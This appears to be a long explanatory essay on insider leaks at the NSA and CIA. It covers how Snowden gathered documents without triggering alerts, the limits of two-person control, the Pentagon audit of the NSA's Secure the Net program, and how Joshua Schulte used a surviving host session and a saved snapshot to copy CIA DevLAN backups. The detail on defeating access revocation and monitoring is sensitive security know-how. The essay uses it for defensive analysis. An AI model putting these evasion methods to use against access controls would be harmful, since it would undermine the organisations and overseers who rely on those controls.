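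Snowden's new desk did not have the type of workstation he had been using to remove documents, so he returned after hours to his former desk, a twenty-minute drive away, where he could still enter the building and use the machine. The committee noted that he had no work reason to go there. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* raises the possibility that his old administrator's privileges were still active, but nobody has confirmed it.

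On May 15, 2013, Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3 and reported him to the NSA on June 5, the day Greenwald published the first story.

### Why the copying looked normal

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off. The committee attributed this to his legitimate work, which involved moving large amounts of data between SharePoint servers. Software could record each transfer but not the reason for it. In a footnote, the committee specified that he was authorized to move large quantities of data within the NSA's network, but not to take data off it for disclosure.

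Officials told NPR that Snowden's job also included finding especially sensitive documents on the intranet site and moving them somewhere more secure. His supervisors could see him handling these documents but did not realize he was keeping copies. "He was observed [moving documents], but it was his job," one official said.

In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive held far more data than most other employees' drives, and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation, part of which the government redacted, that was consistent with his duties. The declassified text mentions no follow-up. This may be the same episode as the complaint about his storage quota, which he says led to Heartbeat. If so, by his account, the colleague's question led to a larger, officially approved collection.

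The colleague was the only person known to have questioned the copying while it was happening, and probably had no good way to check the answer. Checking would have meant opening the files, which an administrator is not supposed to do without a reason, or going to a manager with a suspicion about someone whose job was moving files. A rule requiring supervisors to review unusual storage use would at least have made going to a manager routine.

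### How many documents

The House Intelligence Committee wrote that Snowden removed 1.5 million documents from NSANet and JWICS, enough to make a pile more than three miles high. The number is "more than 1.5 million" in the report's summary and "nearly 1.5 million" in its body. When the committee released the declassified version, it wrote "an estimated 1.5 million".

Earlier figures had varied even more. Greenwald first said he and Poitras had received 10,000 files, and the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said Snowden had taken as many as 200,000. Business Insider's *NSA* recounts that the agency then told CBS the total was 1.7 million. The Register (2015) traced that figure to talking points issued to politicians. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, later lowered it to about 1.5 million, but Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take?* stressed that both numbers were estimates.

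After he retired, Alexander said that nobody "really knows what he [Snowden] actually took with him", in an interview reproduced in The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014). The NSA could count only the files Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter who has worked with some of the files, wrote in The New York Review of Books that "touched" essentially meant indexed by a search program Snowden had run on the NSA's servers. Snowden says he took far fewer files than he touched. Truthdig's *Surveillance, Spying Practices Have Brought U.S. to ‘Brink of the Abyss’* quotes him telling Wired that he had tried to leave a trail showing investigators which files he had taken and which he had only touched.

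The count also leaves out 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an Army message system. emptywheel's *One-Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) points out that including them would bring the total to almost 1.9 million. Because nobody would choose to download so many blank documents, they are good evidence that he was collecting indiscriminately. They also make it doubtful that he knew what all the documents in the total contained, or intended to leak them all.

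The archive that journalists Poitras and Gellman unlocked in May 2013 held about 50,000 documents, and The Guardian put its own at around 58,000. Greenwald said in 2023 that the full archive held "hundreds of thousands of documents, if not more". By November 2026 news organizations had published 813 of them, not counting a large set of internal newsletters.

The figure of 1.5 million is therefore best read as an estimate of how many documents Snowden reached by searching and downloading, not how many he removed. The number he reached is the more useful measure of how exposed the networks were, and nobody seriously disputes that it exceeded a million.

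The NSA could not say what Snowden had kept, and investigators concluded that they might never know the full extent, according to a New York Times report relayed by WGBH (2013). So the Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution. The intelligence agencies assessed only those that had appeared in the press, and by May 2016 they had no plans to examine the rest. The committee criticized this.

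### The committee's evidence

The committee called its work a review rather than an investigation. To avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, its staff did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department had identified as a potential witness. They interviewed officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers and supervisors, rather than speaking to those people directly. The story about the fellow administrator, for example, came from an NSA attorney. The account of his methods relies heavily on a paper the NSA wrote in October 2014, and much of it remains secret, as The Intercept noted.

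Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists to whom Snowden gave archives, published a rebuttal when only the summary was public. His main examples concern Snowden's life before the NSA. The summary states that Snowden left Army training because of shin splints, not broken legs, and never obtained a high school equivalency. Gellman had seen Army papers recording a diagnosis of stress fractures in both shins, and state records showing that Snowden scored 3,550 on the equivalency test, with a pass mark of 2,250. The summary also accuses Snowden of doctoring his CIA performance evaluations. Gellman wrote that Snowden had demonstrated a security flaw with his supervisor's permission and changed only how the page looked.

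The committee was more careful on some of these points in its full report, released later in 2016. It conceded in one footnote that untreated shin splints can progress to stress fractures, and acknowledged in another that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen records of the diploma. According to the report, the "doctored" evaluations involved "manipulating the font". Snowden called the report "rifled with obvious falsehoods".

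Gellman also doubted that Snowden had stolen the answers to the hacking unit's test, because the military gives that exam to new recruits and Snowden was an experienced engineer. Gellman did not contest the download tools or the searches of colleagues' drives. Snowden has since confirmed much of the outline. He admitted in 2019 that he "wrote some scrapers", and his memoir describes the hoarding and the trouble over storage. The committee's summary is unreliable about his character but more reliable about his methods, though the extent of the password sharing is still in dispute.

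Whether Snowden was a whistleblower is a separate argument. The committee said he was not legally one, because he never took a complaint to an inspector general or to Congress, and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Snowden said he had raised concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. VICE News' *Snowden Tried to Tell NSA About His Concerns* reports that colleagues remembered conversations about privacy and the Constitution, which the NSA's counterintelligence chief concluded did not count. Snowden also argued that the law did not protect contractors like him from retaliation. The committee replied that a Defense Department regulation did, though it conceded that the main whistleblower statute for intelligence staff does not explicitly prohibit reprisals. His supporters point to the results. An appeals court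 ruled the bulk collection of Americans' calling records illegal, and Congress ended it. Savage credits the leaks with both but thinks they also taught some terrorists and hostile governments to avoid surveillance. Snowden has said he would come home for trial if he could argue that he acted in the public interest, a defense the Espionage Act does not allow.

### Three simple measures

The committee believed that "relatively simple changes" would have greatly reduced the number of files Snowden could remove, or stopped him altogether. It named three: automatically detecting malicious use of tools like Wget, physically disabling removable media on the workstations of staff who didn't need it for their work, and requiring two-person control for transfers to removable media. The last two restrict copying to removable media, so they would have affected everything he carried out, however he had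 obtained it. Detecting misuse of tools like Wget would have affected some of his ways of obtaining files much more than others.

| Route | What it depended on | Did it need an administrator? | Would detecting download tools have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk downloading of shared pages | Pages open to all cleared staff | Not to read them, but the post supplied the tools and a reason to use them | Yes, unless his boss had approved the downloading |
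| Colleagues' network drives | Rights over other people's files | Yes | Probably not |
| Colleagues' credentials | Co-workers' trust | No, but the post made the request plausible | Only if he used the tools while signed in as someone else |
| Analyst's access | The Booz Allen job | No, though he removed the files from his old desk | Only if he used the tools there |

Wget is easy to detect, but its malicious use is much harder to spot because the NSA kept the program for its administrators, and Snowden was one of them. If his boss had approved Heartbeat, Snowden would have explained an alert about mass downloading and probably received an exemption. Such alerts would have worked best against someone like Manning, who didn't have that excuse.

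Disabling removable media would have worked if the NSA had decided that Snowden had no work reason to use it. It is uncertain whether the NSA would have decided that in 2012, since administrators often need to load software or rescue data. One of the NSA documents the committee cites is titled "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive", which suggests that somebody had to account for the drives, but the government redacted the passage it supports. The case is much clearer for the spring of 2013, when Snowden was an analyst in another building and had no reason to use removable media at his old desk. Enforcing the rule there would have stopped him from copying the intercepted messages and everything else he copied in the new job. Closing off a person's old workstation and access to the old building on the day they change jobs would also have stopped him, though the committee did not list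 this measure.

Two-person control is the strongest of the three measures because it does not depend on anyone deciding in advance whether an administrator has a good reason. Snowden would have needed a partner every time he copied files to removable media. If the committee's account is right, several colleagues gave him their credentials and another accepted his explanation for an overflowing drive, so some of them might well have approved a transfer he described as routine. But he would have had to ask many times, and one skeptical colleague would have been enough to expose him. The committee's claim that the measures would have dramatically reduced the loss is therefore easier to accept than its suggestion that they might have prevented it.

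None of the three would have kept Snowden from reading his colleagues' drives. To prevent that, the NSA would have had to revoke his access to them or make sure that someone else saw each time he used it.

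## The NSA's two-person rule and the Secure the Net program

After Edward Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013, the NSA announced that its administrators would no longer handle sensitive data alone, and it started a set of security projects called Secure the Net. Requiring a second person protects well against one disloyal administrator, provided the second person pays attention and does not share the administrator's motives. The NSA had trouble carrying out the rule. When Pentagon auditors examined Secure the Net in 2016, the agency could not show how many people had held privileged access before the leaks, and the number who held it was growing.

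### From nuclear weapons to cryptographic keys

Under two-person control, two authorized people must both be present for a sensitive action or both approve it. The American military has long applied this rule to nuclear weapons, because a single disloyal or disturbed officer could otherwise cause a catastrophe. Big Think's *Pity The Honest System Administrator* quotes Dale Meyerrose, a former chief information officer for the intelligence agencies, as saying, "We've had a two-man rule ever since we had nuclear weapons." Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that the rule was still rare in computing in 2013.

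The US Navy extended the rule to cryptographic keys after one of its worst spy cases. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to *Ultra and the Walker Case*. The FBI arrested him in May 1985 along with his son, his brother and a friend, Jerry Whitworth, also a former Navy communications specialist. Walker said he might have carried on if not for his ex-wife, Barbara, whom his Soviet handlers had warned him about, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014).

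A cryptographic key is the secret setting that scrambles and unscrambles messages. Anyone with the key and the right equipment can read every message scrambled with it, on any subject. Walker was therefore in much the same position as a computer administrator, because his job gave him the means to expose all the messages even though he had no need to know what most of them said.

The Navy first responded by planning to cut the number of people with access to classified material, telling commanders to evaluate their security officers personally, and starting random briefcase checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. It then put key material under two-person control, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) recalled in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. A veteran who had worked under the rule wrote in a comment on a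 post by Schneier (2005) that the Navy divided the staff into two groups with different safe combinations, so that opening a safe took a member of each. He called the result "a scheduling nightmare".

### Presence in the room and approval in software

The Navy's safes could be opened only with both people present. *The NSA and Snowden* (Toxen, 2014) recommends applying the same rule in data centers by putting two locks on each cage of servers and giving the keys to different people. The second person can then stop a colleague from walking off with a disk. But administrators do most of their work over the network and seldom touch a server. Toxen saw no sign that Snowden had exploited weak physical security, so a locked server room would probably not have stopped him.

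When an administrator works over a network, software can enforce the two-person rule by holding a command until a second authorized person approves it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, calls this dual authorization. Its catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lets each organization choose which privileged commands need it. Some AI companies now use a similar procedure for access to model weights.

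The NSA had known about this method for decades. Toxen traces it to the Orange Book, a standard for secure computers that the agency issued in the 1980s. Under the scheme he describes, one administrator queues a change, such as a new account, and it takes effect only after a second administrator approves it. The second administrator cannot start changes, so neither can create a false account alone.

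Unlike requiring a second person to be present, requiring approval in software leaves a record and works across any distance. But it covers only the actions listed as needing approval. If an agency requires approval for creating accounts but not for reading other people's files, an administrator could still search network drives as Snowden did. Whoever administers the computer running the approval software may also be able to switch it off, so someone other than the administrators it restricts has to run it.

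Toxen proposed a stricter version of the two-person rule for moving data by removable disk. The administrator who copies the files would have to encrypt them with a colleague's public key, so that only the colleague's secret key could decrypt them. Without the colleague's help, neither the administrator carrying the disk nor anyone who stole it could read the files. The scheme works only if the people who make transfers have no administrative rights on the machines at either end, which means dividing the job Snowden did among several people.

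### What a second person adds

Suppose an agency has 100 administrators, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of turning disloyal in a given year. The chance that all of them stay loyal that year is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The agency therefore has about a 9.5% chance of at least one disloyal administrator, but only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. If one person can steal data alone, the agency should expect a year with a potential thief about once a decade, compared with about once in two centuries if a theft takes two willing people.

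Even that overstates the danger, because the two disloyal administrators also have to work together. If the agency divides its staff into 50 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair has two disloyal members is about 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000. If administrators can choose their own partners, the chance rises back toward 0.5%, since two disloyal administrators who have found each other will ask each other for approval.

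These figures are based on the assumption that a loyal partner always refuses improper requests. In practice, a loyal partner may misunderstand a request, trust the person making it or be in a hurry. The next table shows how often a theft succeeds when loyal partners catch only some improper requests and judge each one independently.

| Share of improper requests that partners catch | Theft needing one approval | Theft needing five | Theft needing 100 |
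|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | Practically never |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 13% |

Even very inattentive partners are a serious obstacle if a thief needs enough approvals. If one approval covers a whole server, the thief has to deceive only one person once. If each approval covers at most 10,000 documents, a thief who wants a million has to ask 100 times, and will probably fail even if partners notice only one improper request in fifty. An agency may find it easier to limit the size of each transfer than to make its staff more alert.

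The calculation for repeated requests overstates the protection if the same person approves them all. Suppose half the staff catch every improper request and the other half approve anything. A thief whose fixed partner is careless will get all five requests needed for the theft approved, so the theft succeeds half the time instead of 3% of the time. Randomly assigning a different partner to each request restores the 3% rate. The system has to choose the approver, because a thief who can choose will soon learn which colleagues don't read what they approve.

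### Shared motives and tired partners

Guidance on separating duties usually assumes that two people are much less likely to misbehave together than one is alone. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* states this as the general principle behind the control. The assumption is true if people turn disloyal for private reasons unrelated to their colleagues, such as debt or resentment of a supervisor.

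Some motives affect many people at once. If administrators learn that their agency is doing something they consider illegal, several of them may decide to act in the same year. Suppose the annual chance of disloyalty is zero in nine years out of ten, but rises to 1% for everyone in the tenth. The long-run average is still 0.1%, but the average chance of two or more disloyal administrators in a year rises from 0.5% to about 2.6%, even though the chance of at least one falls from 9.5% to 6.3%. A two-person rule is therefore a weaker defense against leaks motivated by conscience than the simple calculation suggests. It still helps, because each would-be leaker has to guess which colleague feels the same way, and a wrong guess ends the attempt.

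Two-person control can also fail if a spy recruits the second person. Walker's ring included two communications specialists who had access to keys and were friends. If the Navy had given each of them one of the two combinations to the same safe, the rule would not have stopped them.

NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the people who give approvals, to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation limits how long any two people work together. Two strangers who are both willing to steal are unlikely to discover this during one shift, but they might after many months as partners. Rotation does not prevent them from being paired, however. If an agency of 100 administrators draws new pairs at random every working day, any two of them have about a 92% chance of being partners at least once in a year.

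Inattention is probably the more common problem, because improper requests are rare. If 100 administrators each make ten requests a day, they make about 250,000 a year. On the original assumptions, the agency would have a thief about once a decade. If that thief needed five approvals, about one request in 500,000 would be improper. Most partners would never see one, and would have good reason to click "approve" and get back to their own work. An agency could counter this by occasionally planting false requests and recording who approves them.

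A partner also has to understand the request. A related NIST control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires two qualified people who can judge whether a proposed change is correct, and makes both accountable for it. A guard posted beside each administrator would not meet this requirement. The control would also have made the colleague who asked Snowden about his overfull network drive responsible for checking his answer. That colleague had the skill to check it but no duty to do so, and was not accountable if it was false.

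The two-person rule needs an exception for emergencies. If a server that supports troops in combat fails, the one administrator on duty has to be able to repair it. An earlier version of NIST's guidance, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, exempted organizations from dual authorization when public or environmental safety demanded an immediate response. Under the current text, organizations need only consider the risk that a delay would create. The change is sensible because a blanket exemption gives a disloyal administrator an incentive to invent or cause an emergency. An agency can instead let one person act, immediately alert several others, and have somebody review the work the next day.

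Schneier called two-person control "effective, if expensive", but Toxen thought it would be cheap. He put the NSA's workforce at about 40,000 employees and perhaps as many contractors, and calculated that hiring another 1,000 administrators to watch the existing ones would add about 1% to the payroll. His estimate leaves out the delay to every job that has to wait for a partner and the difficulty of finding 1,000 more people with the right skills and clearance. If the new staff had full administrative rights, they would also double the number of people who could betray the agency. Toxen's division of roles avoids most of this added risk, because people who approve changes cannot make them.

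### What Keith Alexander announced

On June 18, 2013, less than two weeks after the first news story, NSA director Keith Alexander told the House Intelligence Committee that he was working with the director of national intelligence on a two-person rule for system administrators. He also wanted a way to block people from taking information out of the agency's systems. He called this "work in progress", according to the transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing* (2013).

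Representative Jan Schakowsky asked how many people had been in Snowden's position. Alexander said there were "on the order of a thousand" system administrators. Most were contractors, he said, because the NSA had outsourced much of its computer work 12 or 13 years earlier. When she asked whether there were more than a thousand, he said the agency was still counting and promised her an accurate number.

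A month later, at the Aspen Security Forum, Alexander said that only a few administrators, instead of all of them, would be able to write to removable media, and that they would need a second person to do it. The NSA would also lock its server rooms and require two people to enter. In the interview published as *Clear and Present Danger*, he said the agency was testing these measures on behalf of the Pentagon and the other intelligence agencies. He said administrators need removable media to do their work and that the restrictions made the job "twice as hard". In a passage that Schneier quotes, Alexander said the NSA had about 15,000 sites to fix, so the rule would take time to spread.

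Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, described a broader rule at the same conference. According to Fox News, he said that administrators now had to work with a colleague when they accessed sensitive compartmented intelligence, and that the two-man rule would apply wherever administrators had "elevated" clearance to read such material. The measures Alexander described covered copying to removable media and entering a server room, but not reading, so they would have left an administrator free to search other people's drives from a desk.

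On August 8, Alexander told a conference in New York that the NSA was cutting its system administrators by about 90%, though "not fast enough", according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). Automation would take over much of their work. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would come over several years as the agency moved to a cloud system, in which software moves and stores much of the data that people had handled manually.

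If he had started with 1,000 administrators, such a cut would have left about 100. If each administrator had a 0.1% chance of being disloyal in a given year, the cut would have lowered the chance of at least one disloyal administrator from about 63% to 9.5%, and the chance of two or more from 26% to 0.5%. A rate of 0.1% is probably too high for the NSA, since it implies an average of one disloyal administrator a year among 1,000. At lower rates, the cut reduces both risks by a larger factor. The two reforms would have reinforced each other, because a smaller staff reduces the risk of a disloyal pair much more than the risk of one disloyal person.

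The plan to cut 90% of the NSA's system administrators had critics. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that any administrator would think that much of the work could be automated. He argued that an agency with so much computing power would always need thousands of trusted people to run it, and that some of them would be whistleblowers. Toxen pointed out that people, often contractors, still have to run a cloud. However, the computer services company Unisys had reduced its own administrators from more than 100 to fewer than 15, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). Unisys did not have the NSA's variety of secret systems, though.

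The bigger difficulty with cutting 90 percent of administrators is that a theft, though less likely, may be larger. The remaining 10 percent would each need wider access rights to run the same systems, unless the automation could work without giving anyone control over it. Whoever writes and maintains the automation can usually make it do things it was not meant to do.

Having only 100 administrators would also have made the two-person rule harder to apply through physical presence alone. Covering one post around the clock takes four or five people, so about 20 administrators would be on duty at a time, or ten pairs for an agency with 15,000 sites. They would have had to do nearly all their joint work by approving each other's actions over the network.

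### Congress and the 40 projects

According to the House Intelligence Committee, Congress used the classified annex to the fiscal 2014 intelligence authorization act to direct the NSA to apply a two-person rule to "Tier 3" administrators and some in Tier 2. The government has redacted the descriptions of what each tier can do, but Tier 3 is the one Congress also wanted to shrink. The director of national intelligence was to report on introducing the same rule or similar safeguards at the other agencies, and to make sure they all used the tiers in the same way.

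The NSA began its own program, Secure the Net, in June 2013. It eventually included 40 projects in three groups: tighter controls on computers, tighter controls on data, and more oversight of staff. One project was Alexander's two-person rule for copying to removable media. The agency's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015. That month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had finished 34. The House Intelligence Committee later complained that some fairly simple measures were still unfinished in July 2014, a year after the first disclosures, and that four projects remained unfinished in August 2016.

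Congress asked for an audit from outside the NSA. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports the results of that audit, which ran from January to July 2016. The auditors chose the seven privileged-access projects they thought most important and visited four sites: the NSA's headquarters, its Texas center, its Utah data center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University where the agency is a tenant.

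| Project | Carried out? | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| A new model for system administration | Yes | Tiers of access matched to people's tasks, with a written policy |
| A count of system administrators | Yes | NSA identified them and withdrew privileged access from users who did not need it |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly | Consistent checks on who could enter, but unlocked equipment inside |
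| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly | Some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not effectively | Incomplete coverage of privileged users |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively | No reliable starting figure, and growth afterward |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effectively | No reliable starting figure, and growth afterward |

The NSA had reported at least four of these projects complete between July 2013 and December 2014. The auditors accepted two of the four, the administration model and the count, and rejected the two reductions in numbers. This makes the agency's total of 34 finished projects hard to rely on, although the auditors had chosen projects where failure would be serious rather than a random sample.

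The only two-person control the auditors tested was the one at the server room doors. The seven projects did not include the two-person rule for copying to removable media, which the committee thought would have done much to limit Snowden, so the audit gives no evidence on whether the NSA enforced that rule.

### Unlocked racks

The auditors found that all four NSA sites followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter. But at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, server racks and other sensitive equipment were unlocked. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys and did not sufficiently oversee the people and equipment in the server rooms.

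People enter a server room to work on particular machines, and locked racks keep them out of the others. A pair replacing a disk in one cabinet cannot open the next one. If the racks are unlocked, the security of everything in the room depends on the second person watching the first the whole time, and a pair may well split up to finish sooner. The auditors chose their four sites by judgment, so their findings cannot show how common unlocked racks were across the agency. But they saw unlocked racks at least two and a half years after the director had described locked server rooms as one of his main remedies, and locking a cabinet is among the cheapest measures on the list. The NSA's own inspector general had published an audit of server security in June 2015, but its contents are classified.

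Two-stage authentication requires administrators to prove who they are in at least two separate ways, such as a card and a password, so a borrowed password is useless by itself. The NSA started with the administrators it considered the highest risk, but officials told the auditors that they had no formal process for deciding whom to include first. In 2016 the requirement still did not cover all system and network administrators. The government blacked out most of the findings on monitoring, so the extent of that gap is unknown.

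### The number nobody had

The NSA reported in July 2013 that it had reduced the number of people with privileged access. The auditors repeatedly asked for documents showing the number before and after, but officials could not produce them. Before the leaks, the agency had not known how many privileged users it had. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a manually kept spreadsheet, which officials no longer had by the time of the audit. The agency would therefore have had difficulty supplying the accurate number that Alexander promised Schakowsky.

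The NSA revoked privileged access from a group of users and required them to reapply. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had chosen these users arbitrarily. Between July and September 2013, they had to justify their need by email, and officials reviewed each request before restoring access. Other privileged users kept their access without reapplying. The number of privileged users rose steadily from the start of re-enrollment until May 2016, but the public version of the report omits the figures.

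The NSA took a similar approach to its data transfer agents, who may use removable media on classified systems. The list of these agents had also been kept by hand, and it had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. Officials estimated the total but admitted they could not support the estimate. In January 2014 they canceled everyone's authorization and invited new requests. By March they had received fewer requests than the estimated number of agents, so they declared the reduction complete. The number of agents grew over the following 12 months.

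This does not establish a reduction. Suppose an agency guesses that it has 1,000 data transfer agents, makes everyone reapply, receives 700 requests and reports a 30% cut. A year later it has 850 agents. If the guess was right, the agency is still 15% below where it started. If the real number was 600, it never made a cut and now has 250 more agents than before. Telling these cases apart requires the original count, which the NSA did not have.

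Making people reapply was still worthwhile because it gave the NSA a current list of transfer agents and a stated reason for each, which it would first need if it wanted to remove people later. The deputy chief information officer said the aim had been to overhaul how transfer agents were approved, not to reduce their number. The auditors replied, in effect, that the project's title described a reduction. They thought the NSA should have used the new totals as a baseline for cuts instead of presenting them as a reduction.

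The growth in privileged users is difficult to reconcile with the 90% cut in system administrators that Alexander had announced. Privileged users include others besides system administrators, so the number of administrators could in theory have fallen while the total rose, but nothing in the published findings suggests a fall on anything like that scale. Growth alone does not prove that people had rights they didn't need, because an agency that takes on more work may need more administrators, and a better register may include people whom an earlier one missed.

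### The NSA's reply

The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The NSA had chosen its projects in working groups that kept no record of their discussions, and it had set no criteria for when a project was finished. In some cases it declared a project complete before writing the internal report on it. It did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years into the campaign. The deputy chief information officer said more than once that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks and planning for them.

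Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, asked the auditors to reword that last point to say that the agency had taken a "tactical and reactionary" approach because the need to limit insider threats was urgent. The auditors agreed with the description but kept their sentence. Smithberger also objected that they seemed to think insider risk could be eliminated, and said it had not been feasible to finish every project by June 2015. In his covering letter he called the agency's progress in a short time "a good news story". He wrote that there were "no silver bullets" in network security, and that the NSA relied on several layers of defense while its missions changed daily.

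His argument about urgency was reasonable for June 2013, when the NSA did not know exactly what Snowden had taken or whether anyone else was doing the same. A few months of planning would have left the same weaknesses open. The argument is less convincing for 2015 and 2016, when the emergency was over. Locking racks and keeping an accurate list of privileged users do not depend on the agency's current missions.

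Smithberger accepted every recommendation, including one for a strategy with deadlines for extending two-stage authentication and automated monitoring to all system and network administrators. But his authentication plan left out some administrators, and he did not commit to automated monitoring of everyone with privileged access. He also did not say how the NSA would ensure that different officials used the same standards when they granted privileged access or transfer authority. The auditors asked him to respond again by September 27, 2016.

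The government publicly released a redacted version of the findings in June 2017. Government Executive (2017) reported that the NSA had implemented four of the seven measures, a total that includes the two it had only partly implemented. The agency said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov that it had "never stopped seeking" improvements.

Congress had told the NSA to plan to finish the security improvements to its networks by the end of 2018, including on systems outside the buildings it controlled. The House Intelligence Committee was also concerned about the other agencies, and wanted the inspector general for the intelligence agencies to assess what six of them, including the CIA, had done since Snowden. In August 2016, the CIA's own inspector general had found that the agency still did not require a physical token or similar second proof of identity from privileged users of its main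 systems.

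## Joshua Schulte and the CIA's development network, 2016

In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA, copied the archive of the agency's hacking tools from a closed network called DevLAN and later sent it to WikiLeaks. Four days before the copying, the agency had revoked his administrative rights over the servers that ran the archive. It missed a login key and an open session, and he used the session to reach a backup that held nearly everything. The CIA found out in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish. DevLAN lacked the monitoring that the agency used on its main office network because the unit that owned DevLAN ran it separately.

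### What DevLAN held

The CIA's Engineering Development Group wrote programs for spying on the computers of foreign governments and terrorists. At Schulte's first trial, Jeremy Weber, a developer in the group, testified that a fence and armed guards protected its compound west of Washington (trial transcript, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte*, U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2020). He said staff went through turnstiles with a badge and a code, worked in vaulted rooms and left their phones outside.

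DevLAN carried information classified up to Top Secret and had no connection to the internet. Patrick Leedom, a forensic expert who worked with the FBI, testified at the second trial that it had about 180 users (*United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte*, U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2022). The developers wrote up their projects on Confluence, an internal wiki, and kept the source code of their tools in Stash, both made by the software company Atlassian. A file server stored personal folders, finished tools and backups.

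A hacking tool is useful only while its targets can't recognize it or trace it to its maker. Weber explained that a government finding one of these programs on its computers might not know whose it was, but could use the leaked documents to trace it to the CIA. The leak therefore endangered operations already under way, and it forced the group to rebuild many of its tools.

The guards and the lack of an internet connection protected the network from outsiders, but much less from people working inside. Schulte understood this better than most because he was the main author of Brutal Kangaroo, a set of tools that used thumb drives to get data out of networks with no outside connection.

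### A developer with a second job

DevLAN's infrastructure branch (ISB) ran the switches and the central directory of users. But developers maintained the Atlassian programs, because a developer had introduced them and set them up. When he left for another assignment, he passed the work to Weber, who shared it with Schulte. People were already discussing a handover in January 2016, three months before the theft, when Schulte sent an email with the subject "Migration of Atlassian servers and support back to ISB".

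Leedom distinguished several levels of control. An administrator of the Confluence website could edit or delete other people's pages. An administrator of the virtual machine that ran Confluence could also access its underlying files. An administrator of the host, the physical server that ran the virtual machine, could start or stop every virtual machine on it, or restore any of them to an earlier state. Schulte had rights at all of these levels. Weber testified that Schulte could read all the material that WikiLeaks later published, though not everyone in the group could.

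### The dispute and the removal of his rights

Weber considered Schulte a friend until late 2015 or early 2016, when Schulte became "increasingly belligerent" toward another developer. In March 2016 managers moved Schulte to a different branch and took him off one of his projects. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* that he used his administrative rights in April to regain control of the project.

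Weber noticed the change in the logs and told management immediately. He said Schulte had received explicit instructions on how to set the permissions, and the group could no longer trust him as an administrator. The center's leaders decided that developers in general should hand their administrative rights to another division. On April 16, administrators came in to transfer the rights.

They had to do more than change passwords, because an administrator can also sign in to a server with a pair of cryptographic keys. Leedom compared the half stored on the server to a lock on a door, and the half on the user's computer to the key that opens it. Changing the server's password does not remove the half stored there. A session that is already open can also survive a password change, because the server usually checks credentials only when the session starts.

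The table follows Leedom's account of the changes, which appears in the February 12 transcript of the first trial, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020).

| Way in | What the administrators did on April 16 | What Schulte still had |
|---|---|---|
| Password for the Confluence machine | Changed it | The old password still worked in a saved copy of the machine |
| Keys on the Confluence machine | Deleted them all and installed a single new one | The saved copy still accepted the old keys |
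| Administrative password for the host | Changed it | An administrator session he had opened on April 15 |
| Schulte's key on the host | Left it in place | He could start new sessions |

Schulte used the surviving session on April 18, two days after he was supposed to have lost his rights. Nobody noticed.

The managers acted quickly and were right to remove an untrustworthy administrator's rights, but they locked him out of Confluence alone. He kept his more powerful access, to the host that controlled the Confluence machine, so the lockout achieved little. Checking the host for open sessions would have taken a few minutes. Just-in-time access, which ends automatically after a set time, would have made the removal depend less on somebody remembering every key.

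### The snapshot and the backup

Before changing the passwords on the Confluence machine, the administrators saved a snapshot of it in case the new passwords caused problems. A snapshot records a virtual machine at one moment, including its files, settings and even the windows open on its screen. If an update goes wrong, an administrator can return the machine to that moment. Taking a snapshot before a risky change is good practice.

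But the snapshot also preserved the old passwords and keys. On April 20, after other developers had gone home, Schulte used his session on the host to revert Confluence to its state before the change, which made him an administrator of the machine again. Leedom testified that the machine stayed in that state for a little over an hour while Schulte copied a backup. Schulte then restored the machine to its current state and deleted log files.

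Anyone who controls the host can undo a removal of rights in this way as long as a snapshot from before the removal exists. The administrators could have prevented this by first revoking Schulte's control of the host, or by deleting the snapshot as soon as they knew the new passwords worked.

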